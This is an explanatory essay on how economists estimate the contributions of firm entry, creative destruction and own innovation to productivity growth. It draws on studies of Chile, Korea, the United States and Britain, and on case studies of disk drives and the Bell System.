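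| Country and period | Annual growth of GDP per working-age person | Net entry, original method | Net entry, Melitz-Polanec method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile 1995–1998 | 4.0% | 50% | 22% |
| Chile 2001–2006 | 2.7% | 23% | −51% |
| Korea 1992–1997 | 6.1% | 48% | 4% |
| Korea 2001–2006 | 4.3% | 37% | −3% |
| Korea 2009–2014 | 3.0% | 25% | −17% |

They combined these results with earlier ones for China, Japan, Portugal, Britain, the United States and the same two countries. When GDP per working-age person grew by less than 4 percent a year, net entry accounted for an average of 22 percent of manufacturing productivity growth. When GDP per working-age person grew faster, the share averaged 47 percent and ranged from 37 to 58 percent.

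Some of these figures depend on a conversion to five-year periods. The data for Chile's period of fast growth cover only three years and give 35.5 percent, which Asturias and colleagues converted to 50 percent using a model. But the conversion hardly affects the overall comparison, because the unconverted averages are 21 and 47 percent.

Both columns of the table show the same pattern, but at different levels. A figure of −51 percent means that the average productivity of Chile's surviving factories grew about one and a half times as much as the industry average, and that openings and closures pulled the industry average down. In Korea, net entry's share in the period of fastest growth is nearly half by one method and almost nothing by the other.

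Korean factories that opened between 1992 and 1997 were 15 percent more productive than their industries had been in 1992. But their industries had improved by 19 percent over the same period, so the new factories were below average by 1997. In Chile's period of fast growth, new factories were above average. They were 28 percent more productive than the industry had been at the start, while the industry had improved by 18 percent.

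Asturias and colleagues attribute net entry's larger share of productivity growth in fast-growing periods to the relative productivity of entering and closing plants, since their market shares did not change consistently. Korea's last two periods support this only in part. Entrants held 27 percent of the market in both periods. They were 7 percent more productive than the industry's starting average in the faster period and 2 percent less productive in the slower one. But they were about 10 percent less productive than the ending average in both periods, so the difference between the two groups of entrants came mainly from faster improvement across the whole industry. Closing plants differed more clearly, at 19 percent below average productivity in the faster period and 10 percent below in the slower one.

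The link between fast growth and entry also does not hold in ordinary booms and recessions. In the United States, net entry's share of productivity growth was lowest in 1982–87, when the economy grew fastest, and Foster and colleagues found that it is generally larger in downturns. If the link is real, it probably applies to countries catching up with richer ones, where a new factory can bring in foreign technology that local firms lack.

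### Simulated reforms

Asturias and colleagues built a model in which faster growth can raise the contribution of entry, or entry can raise growth. Potential founders pay a fee to learn how productive their firm would be, and they open it only if it would make money. The average quality of new ideas improves by 2 percent a year, existing firms improve slightly more slowly, and firms close when they can no longer cover their costs.

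They matched the model to the American economy, including a net entry share of 25 percent. They then made three copies of the model, raised one barrier in each until the economy was 15 percent poorer, and simulated a reform that removed the barrier.

| Reform | GDP growth, percent a year for five years | TFP growth, percent a year | Net entry's share of the change in TFP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 1.3 | 25% |
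| Cheaper to start a firm | 4.6 | 2.9 | 60% |
| Easier for new firms to use the best technology | 4.6 | 2.7 | 60% |
| Cheaper to keep a firm running | 4.1 | −1.1 | 89% |

The first two reforms produce roughly what happened in Chile and Korea, where governments had made it easier for foreigners to invest and had reformed their financial systems. Korea had also promoted competition. In both simulations, more productive firms enter and less productive ones close. However, the entrants' market share doubles in the model, while it did not rise consistently in the two countries.

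Firm entry can cause productivity growth or result from it. When starting a firm becomes cheaper, more people try it, competition forces out weak firms and productivity rises. When better technology becomes available, new firms are more productive, so more people want to start one. The results differ noticeably only in the number of people who consider founding a firm. Many of them never open one, so they don't appear in business statistics. A government therefore cannot use productivity accounting to determine which explanation applies to its country.

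The third reform shows that a high share for net entry need not be a sign of improvement. Lower running costs keep weak firms alive, so GDP rises while productivity falls, and net entry accounts for 89 percent of the fall. Asturias and colleagues also simulated an improvement that benefited every firm equally, which raised growth but lowered the share of net entry.

After each reform, growth returns to 2 percent within about fifteen years. In the model, long-run growth depends by assumption only on how fast new ideas improve, so the reforms make the economy richer but do not permanently raise its growth rate. Although newcomers' progress determines all long-run growth there, the original method attributes only 25 percent of growth to net entry, and Melitz and Polanec's method only 6 percent.

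### Low prices and good locations

Census records usually give a producer's revenue, not the quantity it made. Economists divide the revenue by a price index for the whole industry, which works well only if all producers charge similar prices. Suppose an old bakery makes 100 loaves an hour and sells them for $1.00 each, while a new one makes 110 and sells them for $0.90 to attract customers. The new bakery takes in $99 an hour and the old one $100, so the new bakery looks 1 percent less productive even though it is 10 percent more productive.

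Foster, Haltiwanger and Chad Syverson examined this problem in a 2008 article on makers of nearly uniform products, such as concrete and sugar, for which the census recorded physical quantities. Young producers charged less than established ones, so studies based on revenue understate entrants' productivity in industries like these, and therefore how much net entry contributes to growth. Correcting for prices might also narrow the productivity gap between new and surviving factories in Korea, if the new ones also charged less.

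For most products, a price difference is harder to interpret, because a high price can reflect either better quality or a lack of competition. In their retail study, Foster and colleagues simulated shops that differ in both efficiency and local demand. Measured productivity was a reasonable guide to true productivity, with a correlation of 0.8. But it also had a correlation of 0.8 with demand, while the correlation between true productivity and demand was only 0.15. An inefficient shop on a busy corner can therefore look efficient.

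Sales per hour also don't account for the quality of service. Smith and colleagues point out that dollar stores may have high measured productivity because they put less effort into the shopping experience. A store that saves labour by making customers wait longer for help appears more productive.

### What would have happened without the entrant

In the three-firm example, net entry accounted for 6.0 of the 8.6 points of growth. Even perfect measurements would not show how much growth the entrant caused, because that depends on what the other firms would have done if it had never opened.

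| Without the entrant | Average at the end | Growth the entrant caused |
|---|---|---|
| The weak firm stays open, and the other two improve anyway | 98.6 | 6.0 |
| The weak firm closes anyway, and the other two improve and share its customers | 103.25 | 1.35 |
| The weak firm stays open, and the other two do not improve | 96 | 8.6 |

The entrant caused between 16 and 100 percent of the growth, depending on the case, though the records are identical in all three. The original method gives the right answer only in the first case. Melitz and Polanec's entry term gives the right answer in the second, where the survivors could have served the weak firm's customers as well as their own.

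The third case resembles McKinsey's account of American retailing, which Foster and colleagues cite. The consulting firm found that competition from Walmart pushed other retailers to adopt Walmart's technology and methods. When a rival's existing stores improved as a result, the gain counted toward the within term, although Walmart's expansion had caused it. The second case seems more likely where survivors have spare capacity or can easily expand, as a chain can by opening another branch.

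Productivity accounting also does not show how surviving firms improved. When a survivor takes customers from a rival that stays open, the gain is counted among survivors, as are gains from own innovation. Separating the two requires a model of how each kind of innovation changes firm size.

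## Model-based estimates: own innovation against creative destruction

A firm usually gains a few workers when it improves one of its own products, but when it takes over a rival's product, it gains many at once and the rival loses them. Most innovations are not recorded, but payroll records show how many workers every American employer has. Some economists therefore use the sizes of firms' job gains and losses to estimate how much growth comes from own innovation and how much from creative destruction.

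### Inferring innovation from jobs

In the model that Garcia-Macia and colleagues used, customers buy more of a product when it gets better, so its maker needs more workers. A 7.5 percent improvement raises the number needed by about 24 percent. Take two firms that each make one product with 100 workers. If the first improves its own product by 7.5 percent, it grows to 124 workers. If it makes the same improvement to the second firm's product and takes it over, it grows to 224 and the second firm closes. Customers get the same improvement either way, but own innovation creates 24 jobs, while creative destruction creates 124 and destroys 100. (Wages then rise and all firms shed some workers, because the economy has only so many.)

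Neither own innovation nor creative destruction alone would produce an economy like the real one. With own innovation alone, no firm would enter or close, and in the simulations no firm loses more than about a quarter of its jobs in five years. VoxEU (2025) calls such accounts "peaceful theories of growth". With creative destruction alone, as in Klette and Kortum's model, large firms would almost never close, because a firm with sixteen products would have to lose all sixteen. But about 6 percent of large American firms close each year, compared with 8 percent of small firms, even though the large firms are about sixteen times the size. Creative destruction alone would also make most growing firms expand by large amounts. In the data, about a third of job creation comes from firms that less than tripled in size over five years, which is more than creative destruction alone can produce.

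Garcia-Macia and colleagues used the Census Bureau's Longitudinal Business Database for 1983 to 2013, which by the last decade covered 5.3 million private nonfarm firms and 125 million workers. They compared each firm's employment at five-year intervals, after removing the growth or decline of its whole industry. They then simulated an economy of firms and adjusted how often each kind of innovation happens until the simulation matched the real economy as closely as possible on ten statistics. The share of jobs at new firms mainly determines the estimate of how much entrants innovate, the growth of total employment determines the estimate of how many new products appear, and the share of job creation from small changes separates own innovation from takeovers.

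Their growth equation multiplies how often each kind of innovation happens by how much it adds, sums the results and subtracts the loss from products that firms drop, which was negligible. The table shows this calculation for 1983–1993, using the 24 percent rise in demand for workers as the measure of an improvement.

| Kind of innovation | Chance per product in five years | Amount added each time | Contribution |
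|---|---|---|---|
| Owner improves its product | 69.1% | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Another established firm takes it over | 9.4% | 0.244 | 0.023 |
| An entrant takes it over | 21.5% | 0.244 | 0.052 |
| A firm adds a new product | 11.8% | 0.31 | 0.037 |
| Total | | | 0.281 |

In the model, demand for workers rises with the cube of quality, so productivity rises by a factor of the cube root of 1.281, or 8.6 percent in five years. This is about 1.7 percent a year, which matches the official figure. Own innovation supplies 0.169 of the 0.281, or 60 percent. Garcia-Macia and colleagues give 59 percent because they calculated each part separately and the equation is not exactly additive. They assumed that an improvement is the same size whoever makes it, so the split between own innovation and creative destruction follows almost directly from the frequencies in the second column.

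### Three decades of American growth

| | 1983–1993 | 1993–2003 | 2003–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFP growth, percent a year | 1.66 | 2.30 | 1.32 |
| Share from own innovation | 59.1% | 63.5% | 72.7% |
| Share from creative destruction | 27.5% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
| Share from new products | 13.4% | 8.6% | 4.6% |
| Share from entrants, of either kind | 32.5% | 23.0% | 20.8% |

Own innovation was the largest source of growth in every decade, and its share rose only because the other sources contributed less. Established firms' improvements to their own products added 0.98 percentage points a year in the first decade and 0.96 in the last.

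Garcia-Macia and colleagues write that the fall in creative destruction accounts for almost all of the fall in growth between those two decades, but by their own figures it accounts for about half. Growth fell by 0.34 points, of which 0.16 came from creative destruction, 0.16 from new products and 0.02 from own innovation. Since they attribute all new products to entrants, entrants of both kinds account for about three quarters of the fall, so a source that supplies a quarter of growth can account for a much larger share of a change in growth.

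The choice of decades affects this result. Growth fell by 0.98 points from its peak in 1993–2003 to the following decade, and own innovation accounts for half of the decline.

Creative destruction was more important in computing and communications, where TFP grew by 26 percent a year in 1993–2003, up from 12 percent in the decade before. The share of the sector's growth due to creative destruction rose from 17 to 36 percent during the boom and fell to 15 percent afterwards. However, the model assumes steady growth within each decade, which describes this sector badly.

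Hsieh and Klenow (2017), in *The Reallocation Myth*, also attribute about a quarter of American productivity growth to workers moving from firms that failed to innovate to firms that succeeded. They are two of the same three economists, so their estimate is not an independent check.

### Why young firms can matter more

Klenow and Li (2020), in *Innovative Growth Accounting*, used the same database but followed individual establishments, or plants, and treated each as one product. They assumed that own innovation happens only in existing plants, and that new products and takeovers come only from new plants. Under these assumptions, the growth of surviving plants directly measures own innovation.

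Klenow and Li used the size of new plants to separate takeovers from new products. A firm that takes over a typical product and improves it should open a plant somewhat larger than average. Most new plants are small, so they classed most of them as new products. They reasoned similarly about closures. Takeovers should affect large and small plants alike, but the plants that close are mostly small, which suggests that many closed because they had become obsolete. The table gives each group's share of growth from 1982 to 2013.

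| Age of firm | Creative destruction | New products | Own innovation | All growth | Share of jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 7.2% | 23.0% | 0% | 30.3% | 3.3% |
| 1–5 years | 0.7% | 1.2% | 17.1% | 18.9% | 13.4% |
| 6–10 years | 0.7% | 0.9% | 8.1% | 9.7% | 11.2% |
| 11 years or more | 4.4% | 2.1% | 34.6% | 41.1% | 72.1% |
| All firms | 13.0% | 27.2% | 59.8% | 100% | 100% |

Firms up to five years old accounted for almost half of growth and a sixth of jobs, while firms with at least 5,000 workers accounted for only 11 percent of growth and a quarter of jobs. Klenow and Li applied the method to a commercial database for 1996–2005 and estimated that Walmart directly contributed 0.8 percent of growth, twice its share of employment, and that Amazon directly contributed 0.004 percent. These estimates exclude any improvements that rivals made in response.

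Both studies find that own innovation supplies most growth, but Klenow and Li give young firms a much larger role. Growth at young firms can count as own innovation in their estimates because they treat a firm as an entrant only in its first year. If a café opens with four workers and has ten three years later, they count the six extra jobs as a sign of own innovation. Garcia-Macia and colleagues would count all ten as entry. When Klenow and Li treated every firm up to five years old as an entrant, the share of growth from own innovation fell from 60 to 43 percent, while the shares from new products and creative destruction rose to 40 and 17 percent.

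That change relabels young firms' contribution but leaves it at 49 percent. The contribution is larger than in the earlier study mainly because Klenow and Li class most new plants as new products. A new product adds its whole value to the economy, while a takeover adds only the improvement over the existing product. If a takeover raises a product's employment from 100 to 124, only 24 of the 124 jobs, about a fifth, reflect growth. When one small café closes and another opens across town, Garcia-Macia and colleagues would usually infer a takeover. Klenow and Li would usually infer that an obsolete café closed and a new product appeared, and they would attribute several times as much growth to the new café.

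Neither interpretation is clearly right. Klenow and Li better account for the small size of new firms, since established firms are 3.2 times as large as entrants in the data but only 1.5 times in the earlier simulation. But young firms also grow because they are hiring staff and finding customers, and Klenow and Li acknowledge that they may have counted some of this growth as innovation.

Their 13 percent figure for creative destruction also understates the role of replacement in the ordinary sense. By their estimate, 9 to 10 percent of plants become obsolete each year, and new plants replace most of them. Creative destruction and new products together account for 40 percent of growth in their main estimate and 57 percent in the alternative, compared with 27 to 41 percent in the earlier study.

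The two studies' estimates are closer for changes over time. In Klenow and Li's estimates, own innovation accounts for 91 percent of the acceleration in growth after 1995 and 82 percent of the slowdown after 2005. But growth was 0.12 points lower in 2006–2013 than in 1982–1995. The contribution of own innovation was slightly higher in the later period, so new products and creative destruction account for all of that decline.

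### How much the estimates depend on assumptions

The estimated frequency of own innovation in 2003–2013 is 76.9 percent, with a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points because the data cover millions of firms. The choice of what to measure affects the estimate far more than sampling error does, as Garcia-Macia and colleagues showed by repeating their calculation with other data for the same decade.

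| Measure of firms' growth | Creative destruction | New products | Own innovation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs over five years (main estimate) | 22.7% | 4.6% | 72.7% |
| The same, without mergers | 19.7% | 4.1% | 76.2% |
| Value added | 21.3% | 4.6% | 74.2% |
| Productivity | 49.2% | 9.8% | 41.0% |
| Jobs over one year | 10.9% | 5.6% | 83.4% |

The productivity row allows for firms that hire slowly or face other obstacles to growth. For manufacturers, Garcia-Macia and colleagues could calculate how many workers each firm would have if only its productivity mattered. The changes in these calculated numbers were much larger than the real changes in employment, and large changes indicate creative destruction. But errors in measured productivity also look like large changes, and manufacturing may not be representative of the rest of the economy.

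The one-year row probably has the opposite error and overstates own innovation. A firm that spends four years expanding into a market it has captured will show a series of small gains, which look like own innovation.

The main estimate also does not fully match actual job changes. In 2003–2013, firms that less than tripled in size accounted for 36 percent of job creation in the data but only 21 percent in the simulation, which suggests the simulation has too much creative destruction. But the simulated established firms are too small relative to entrants, and having them take over more products would correct that. When Garcia-Macia and colleagues let entrants take over mainly weaker products, the fit improved and established firms still supplied 82 percent of growth.

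Two of the estimated frequencies are at the limits the model allows: entrants take over every product that no established firm has improved, and established firms never introduce an entirely new product. Real established firms plainly do introduce such products, so the breakdown in any single row should not be taken too literally.

Creative destruction by large chains can also look like own innovation when judged by a firm's total employment. About 90 percent of the simulated firms have a single product, and fewer than 1 percent have more than three. A real chain of 1,000 stores that opens 50 more grows by only 5 percent, even if every new store takes its customers from local shops. Such openings matter because excluding new and closing establishments lowers job creation from 32.5 to 10.1 percent.

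Klenow and Li avoid this error by following plants, and they still find own innovation to be the largest source of growth. But they make the opposite error when a factory launches a product on an existing line and captures a rival's market, because they count it as improving its own product. The average American manufacturing firm makes almost three times as many products as it has establishments, so this error could be common.

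Argente, Lee and Moreira studied consumer goods from 2006 to 2014 using supermarket scanner data, which track products directly. Kling, in *Disaggregating the economy*, quotes their finding that an important part of product replacement happens inside firms, which supports a large role for own innovation. But they also found that the largest quality changes came from new firms with new products and small firms entering other product lines. If so, Garcia-Macia and colleagues were wrong to assume that all improvements are the same size. If each takeover in 1983–1993 had added twice as much as each own innovation, with the frequencies unchanged, takeovers would have supplied almost half of the growth from better products instead of about a third.

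### Growth that official statistics miss

All these estimates divide up official productivity growth, which may leave out part of what replacement contributes. To separate growth from inflation, statisticians follow the prices of particular items. When an item disappears because another producer has a better one, they usually assume that its quality-adjusted price changed as much as the prices of surviving items. Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2019), in *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction*, argue that this assumption misses growth, because a product that replaces a rival's probably improves on it by more than the average surviving product has improved.

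They illustrate the problem with an economy in which spending grows by 4 percent. Four fifths of products stay the same, and their prices rise by 4 percent. Owners improve another tenth, and rivals replace the last tenth with something better, so the quality-adjusted prices of both groups fall by 6 percent. True inflation and true growth are both 2 percent. But statisticians leave out the replaced tenth and average the other nine tenths, so they measure inflation of 2.9 percent and growth of only 1.1 percent, missing most of the growth that came from rivals.

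Aghion and colleagues estimated the loss in the real economy by measuring whether surviving establishments kept their share of jobs. If survivors shrink relative to newcomers, the newcomers must be offering better value. On this basis, official figures understated growth by 0.54 points a year between 1983 and 2013, more than a fifth of the true total. Hotels, restaurants and shops accounted for over 60 percent of the missing growth, and manufacturing for almost none. Missing growth rose by only 0.17 points after 2005, while official growth fell by 1.7 points, so missing growth explains little of the slowdown.

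Much of this growth came from established firms. In the 2018 working paper, Aghion and colleagues repeated the calculation for firms instead of establishments, and the missing growth fell from 0.54 points to 0.15, or 0.31 after correcting for mergers. As in the retail studies, many new establishments belong to existing firms, and these establishments are larger on average than those of new firms.

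Aghion and colleagues also adapted the method of Garcia-Macia and colleagues to allow for the missing growth. This gave a larger estimate of that growth, about 1 percentage point a year, with some 80 percent of it from creative destruction. They also estimated that takeovers made up about 37 percent of improvements to existing products in 1983–1993 and 27 percent in 2003–2013, compared with 31 and 23 percent in the original estimates. The increase was too small to overturn the earlier result.

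### The cost of keeping weak firms open

A weak firm can also slow growth by using people whom a better firm needs. Acemoglu, Akcigit and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation, Reallocation, and Growth*, built a model in which skilled workers either do research or help run existing businesses as managers and office staff. Firms come in two types, one about 26 percent more capable of innovating than the other. The researchers fitted the model to 9,835 American manufacturers that carried out research or took out patents between 1987 and 1997 and did almost all of the country's industrial research.

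They estimated that 93 percent of entrants start as the better type, but each year about one in five of these firms becomes the weaker type. As a result, weaker firms own most of the products in use. A government that could tell the types apart would close many of the weaker firms and move their skilled workers into research at the better ones, raising growth from 2.26 to 2.94 percent a year.

No real government can identify the types so well, so Acemoglu and colleagues also simulated policies that treat all firms of a given kind alike.

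| Policy | Growth, percent a year | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.26 | 0 |
| Subsidy to established firms' research, 1% of GDP | 2.34 | +0.6% |
| Subsidy to established firms' running costs, 1% of GDP | 2.24 | −0.2% |
| Subsidy to entry, 1% of GDP | 2.25 | −1.6% |
| Best tax on established firms' running costs | 2.54 | +1.4% |

In this model, the tax raises growth by driving out weaker firms, which are more likely to be close to shutting down. It equals 69 percent of the fixed cost of keeping a product going, or about 8 percent of established firms' revenue. Subsidizing entry does not help, because the extra research by entrants discourages research by established firms.

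The size of the benefit is uncertain. In an earlier version, Acemoglu and colleagues estimated that a similar tax, combined with research subsidies, would raise welfare by about 5 percent. The model also assumes that all growth comes from firms taking over products, so it cannot show whether own innovation is more important. It does show how much productivity accounting can confuse own innovation with creative destruction. When Acemoglu and colleagues applied the standard accounting method to their simulated firms, within-firm growth made up 61 percent of the total, although no firm in the simulation tries to improve its own products.

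### Better products and better innovators

Own innovation could supply three quarters of growth without firms getting any better at innovating. If a car maker's engineers make its cars 2 percent better every year, the cars will be more than twice as good after forty years, but the engineers may be no more capable than when they started. The company would become a better innovator only if the yearly improvement rose, from 2 percent to 3 and then 4, without a matching increase in research spending.

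Garcia-Macia and colleagues could not have detected such a change in an individual firm. They assumed that every product has the same chance of improvement within a decade, whatever its owner has done before. As in Klette and Kortum's model, a firm with more products innovates more often, but it never becomes better at improving any one of them.

Acemoglu and colleagues treat the ability to innovate as a property of the firm, but they assume that it can only decline. A firm of the better type can become the weaker type but never change back. The assumption fits some of the evidence, since small young firms in their sample spent 6.4 percent of sales on research and large old ones 3.7 percent. But because the model rules out improvement, its estimates are not evidence that firms never improve.

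Klenow and Li allowed the rate of own innovation to vary with a firm's age and size. Among firms with fewer than 20 workers, the rate at firms over ten years old is about half the rate at firms aged one to five. If firms steadily learned to innovate, the rate should rise with age, though part of the difference probably reflects young firms' early hiring.

The totals also show no lasting acceleration. Own innovation added 0.57 points to annual growth in 1982–1995, 2.09 in 1996–2005 and 0.62 in 2006–2013. Established firms could have become better at innovating and still improved their products no faster, if each new idea was harder to find than the last. Klenow and Li note that their results are compatible with research finding that growth stays steady only because research effort keeps increasing.

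Klenow and Li also leave open whether own innovation and creative destruction are substitutes or complements. When established firms face less creative destruction, they will do more own innovation if the two are substitutes and less if they are complements, as in the model where firms innovate to pull ahead of a rival.

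## Shocks and comparisons: whether more replacement brings faster improvement

When rivals threaten established firms, those firms might improve their products more, or they might improve them less. Job records can't be used to tell which, because they show a firm's growth but not what prompted it. A better test is a case where a new law or court order changed the threat for some firms but not others, but economists have found only a few such cases. They have also compared firms facing different amounts of competition from new technology, which gives weaker evidence about causes but covers far more firms.

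### What rivals' inventions do to a firm

Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, a paper they revised in 2026, estimated how exposed each American public company was to other companies' inventions between 1997 and 2019. They used language models to summarize the patents that each company received over five years and the annual reports in which each company describes its technology. They then turned every summary into a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts about similar technology get similar lists. A company's exposure is a weighted sum over all other companies:

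*E*ᵢ = Σ *s*ᵢⱼ × *v*ⱼ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between company *i*'s technology and company *j*'s patents, and *v*ⱼ is the estimated value of *j*'s patents relative to its size. A maker of photographic film is highly exposed when other companies receive valuable patents on digital cameras. Eastman Kodak was in the most exposed fifth of consumer goods companies from 2005 until its bankruptcy in 2012. Ford's exposure rose from the 39th percentile of the car industry in the late 1990s to the 68th in 2017–2019, as batteries and software became more important to cars.

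An increase in exposure of one standard deviation was associated with profit growth 10.6 percent lower after one year and 29.0 percent lower after five. These are differences in logarithms, so after five years the more exposed company's profits were about a quarter lower than they would otherwise have been. Revenue and employment also fell.

However, one standard deviation is a very large difference between companies in the same industry. In a typical industry and year, a company at the 75th percentile of exposure is only 0.23 standard deviations above one at the 25th. By the same estimates, the more exposed company's profits would be 6 or 7 percent lower after five years.

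Kakhbod and colleagues found no link between companies' exposure to creative destruction and their industry's productivity growth at any horizon from one to five years, either in public companies' revenue per worker or in official productivity figures that include private firms. Such a link might be expected if creative destruction raises productivity. In the most exposed industries, however, the gap in one-year growth in revenue per worker between companies at the 90th and 10th percentiles was 0.56 wider, in logarithms, than in the least exposed industries. This means that the faster company pulled about a further 75 percent ahead of the slower one.

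Innovation that mainly moves business from one company to another would produce this pattern. But the result is weaker evidence about whether creative destruction raises economy-wide growth. The measure counts patents from every industry, so when a phone maker's inventions ruin a camera company, the loss appears in one industry and the gain in another. Official productivity figures also seem to understate the improvement when a rival's product replaces an old one.

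The sample also leaves out private companies, which include most start-ups, and inventions that companies never patent. An improvement like Walmart's way of running shops would hardly be counted. Nothing like an experiment determined which industries were exposed, so slow-growing industries may differ from fast-growing ones in ways that hide a real effect.

### Foreign entrants in Britain

Reforms of the 1980s and early 1990s come closer to an experiment. The European Single Market Programme lowered barriers to entry in some British industries and not others. The British government also sold state-owned companies and intervened in particular industries after investigating mergers and monopolies. *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2007) used these reforms to estimate how established British producers respond when foreign firms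 set up in their industry.

Aghion and colleagues used only the differences in foreign entry that they could predict from the reforms. Simply comparing industries with many and few foreign entrants could mislead, because foreign firms choose where to go and may avoid industries whose British producers are about to improve. The researchers counted a foreign firm as an entrant if it was new to the industry in Britain and opened a new site there, which excludes takeovers of British companies. They followed 5,161 British establishments in 180 industries from 1987 to 1993 and measured how far each industry was behind its American counterpart in output per worker.

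The table shows what happened to the established producers when foreign entrants' share of the industry's workers rose by half a percentage point.

| Industry's distance behind the United States | Change in established producers' annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Small (10th percentile) | +2.0 points |
| Median | +0.7 points |
| Large (90th percentile) | −0.6 points |

The average establishment's productivity grew by only about 1 percent a year, so these are large effects.

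Aghion and colleagues' explanation for the difference is that a firm near the technological frontier may be able to hold off an entrant by innovating, while a firm far behind cannot. Suppose an incumbent earns 80 and a better product would raise this to 100. With probability *p*, a foreign firm arrives and takes the whole market unless the incumbent can match it. An incumbent near the frontier earns 100 if it innovates and expects 80(1 − *p*) if it does not, so it gains 20 + 80*p* from innovating. A laggard loses the market if the entrant arrives, whether or not it has innovated, so its expected gain is 20(1 − *p*). If *p* rises from zero to one half, the gain from innovating increases from 20 to 60 for the advanced firm and falls from 20 to 10 for the laggard.

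Incumbents could also have raised their productivity by copying the newcomers. To check, Aghion and colleagues counted the American patents of 174 companies on the London Stock Exchange and found the same pattern, which suggests that incumbents near the frontier did innovate more. Entry by British firms had no effect on either productivity growth or patents, which suggests that the quality of entrants matters more than their number. Most new British firms were small and probably some way behind the best technology, so they posed little threat to incumbents.

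This is good evidence that the threat of replacement can lead an industry's firms to improve themselves. Productivity accounting would credit that improvement to the incumbents alone. *Entry and Productivity Growth*, an earlier study of the same reforms by Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, found that foreign entry raised the productivity growth of domestic firms on average, and so of the economy.

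The negative effect on laggards matters for poorer countries, where most industries are far behind the frontier. Reforms there could still raise productivity, as they seem to have done in Chile and Korea, but more of the gain would have to come from new factories. That may be one reason net entry accounts for a larger share of productivity growth in countries that are catching up.

The main doubt about the British estimates is whether the reforms raised productivity in ways other than by bringing in foreign rivals. A newly privatized company, for example, may cut its workforce because it has new owners. Aghion and colleagues allowed for changes in imports and profitability, and they got similar results when they used only the European reforms or only the British ones. The two sets of reforms are unlikely to have produced the same misleading pattern, although seven years that include a recession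 are a short period to test this.

### Why disk-drive makers were late

Established makers of computer disk drives constantly faced new competitors, yet many still moved late. The industry's standard disk shrank from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. When the size changed, only about half of the established makers ever produced the new one, and those that did were about two years behind the entrants. Clayton Christensen made the industry the standard example of good companies that miss a new technology.

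Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, measured how much of the delay came from the replacement effect. A company that launched a 3.5-inch drive would lose some of its own sales of 5.25-inch drives, while an entrant had no such sales to lose. A draft of the same study, Igami (2013), describes the method in three steps:

1. Estimate from prices and sales how readily customers switched between the two sizes.
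2. Calculate how much profit each kind of firm would make with any given number of competitors.
3. Find the costs of developing the new drive, separately for incumbents and entrants, that best explain when each firm launched it, waited or left the industry.

Igami then simulated the industry with incumbents that ignored the damage to their old sales, and at least 57 percent of the gap between incumbents and entrants disappeared. He also estimated that incumbents had a substantial cost advantage in developing the new drives and a strong motive to get in before their rivals. On this account, most of the delay was a reasonable decision to protect old profits rather than a result of organizational inertia or a lack of ability.

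The replacement effect could matter this much because the 3.5-inch drive did the same job as the 5.25-inch drive in the same desktop computers. Much of what an incumbent could earn from the new drive would therefore have come at the expense of its existing sales.

The finding about ability is less certain than the finding about incentives because Igami never observed the development costs. He inferred them from what would make each firm's behaviour sensible, assuming that firms foresaw how the market would develop. If the model overstates how many sales of older drives a new drive would displace, it must also understate incumbents' costs to explain why half of them innovated. Other causes, possibly including inertia, could account for up to 43 percent of the gap.

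The whole industry knew roughly which sizes were coming, so each firm had only to design a working product and build a production line. The study shows that experienced firms were probably good at taking a known next step, but it provides little evidence about whether they could have thought of that step themselves.

The disk drive industry later served as a case study of how many competitors an industry needs. Over twenty years, mergers and closures reduced about a dozen global makers to three. Igami and Uetake (2016) estimated a plateau-shaped relationship between competition and innovation in the industry, and their simulations suggest that the best policy would have been to block mergers once only five firms remained. If that is right, an industry can get most of the benefit of competition from a handful of rivals, and the last few mergers do the most damage.

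### The Bell System

AT&T ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. In 1956, it controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance facilities and 85 percent of the local ones. Its manufacturing arm, Western Electric, made more than 90 percent of telephone equipment and sold it to AT&T's local companies. Bell Laboratories did the research. Together they made up the Bell System, which had 598,000 employees.

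Bell Labs shows that a firm can innovate even when no rival could replace it. It was perhaps the most inventive industrial laboratory of its time. Its researchers developed the transistor and cellular telephone technology in 1947, information theory in 1948, the solar cell in 1954, the laser in 1957 and the Unix operating system in 1969. Their work won nine Nobel Prizes and four Turing Awards, the highest honour in computer science. Between 1940 and 1970, the Bell System applied for about 1 percent of all American patents.

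Bell had reasons to innovate that did not depend on competitors. Because it had most of the country's telephones, it gained a great deal from any small saving on each one, which is the advantage of size that Schumpeter's later view relied on. Regulators also set Bell's prices to give it a fixed return on its investment, so it could spend on research with little risk to its profits. The government was also a threat, suing to break up the company in 1949 and again in 1974.

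With those two lawsuits, researchers can study how much other people would have invented if Bell had been less dominant. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) examines the settlement of the first. The government had wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competitors. The Department of Defense, which considered Bell vital to national security, lobbied against this, and a 1956 court order left the company intact. The order instead required Bell to license all its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every industry except telecommunications. This made 7,820 patents free to use, or 1.3 percent of those in force in the United States.

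A new patent has to cite the earlier patents it builds on, so citations show who was using Bell's inventions. Watzinger and colleagues compared citations of Bell's patents with citations of closely matched patents with other owners. In the five years after the order, other companies cited Bell's patents 17 percent more than the comparison implied, which amounts to about 1,000 extra citations. Start-ups and individual inventors increased their use of Bell's patents by 32 percent, and large old companies by only about 6 percent.

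None of the increase came in telephone equipment, the industry the lawsuit was about. The published version of the study, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), confirms that the order had a lasting effect on innovation, but only outside telecommunications. Anyone could now use Bell's technology to design a better telephone, but Bell's local companies would connect only telephones made by Western Electric. In electronics and computing, where Bell did not control the customers, new firms could use its patents and sell what they made. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, later said that the lawsuit had allowed the independent semiconductor industry to get started.

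The second lawsuit went further. Under a settlement of January 1982, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent firms on January 1, 1984. They had to treat all long-distance services equally and could not make equipment, so they were free to buy it from anyone. Between 1982 and 1986, Western Electric's share of their purchases fell from 92 to 58 percent. The number of American companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

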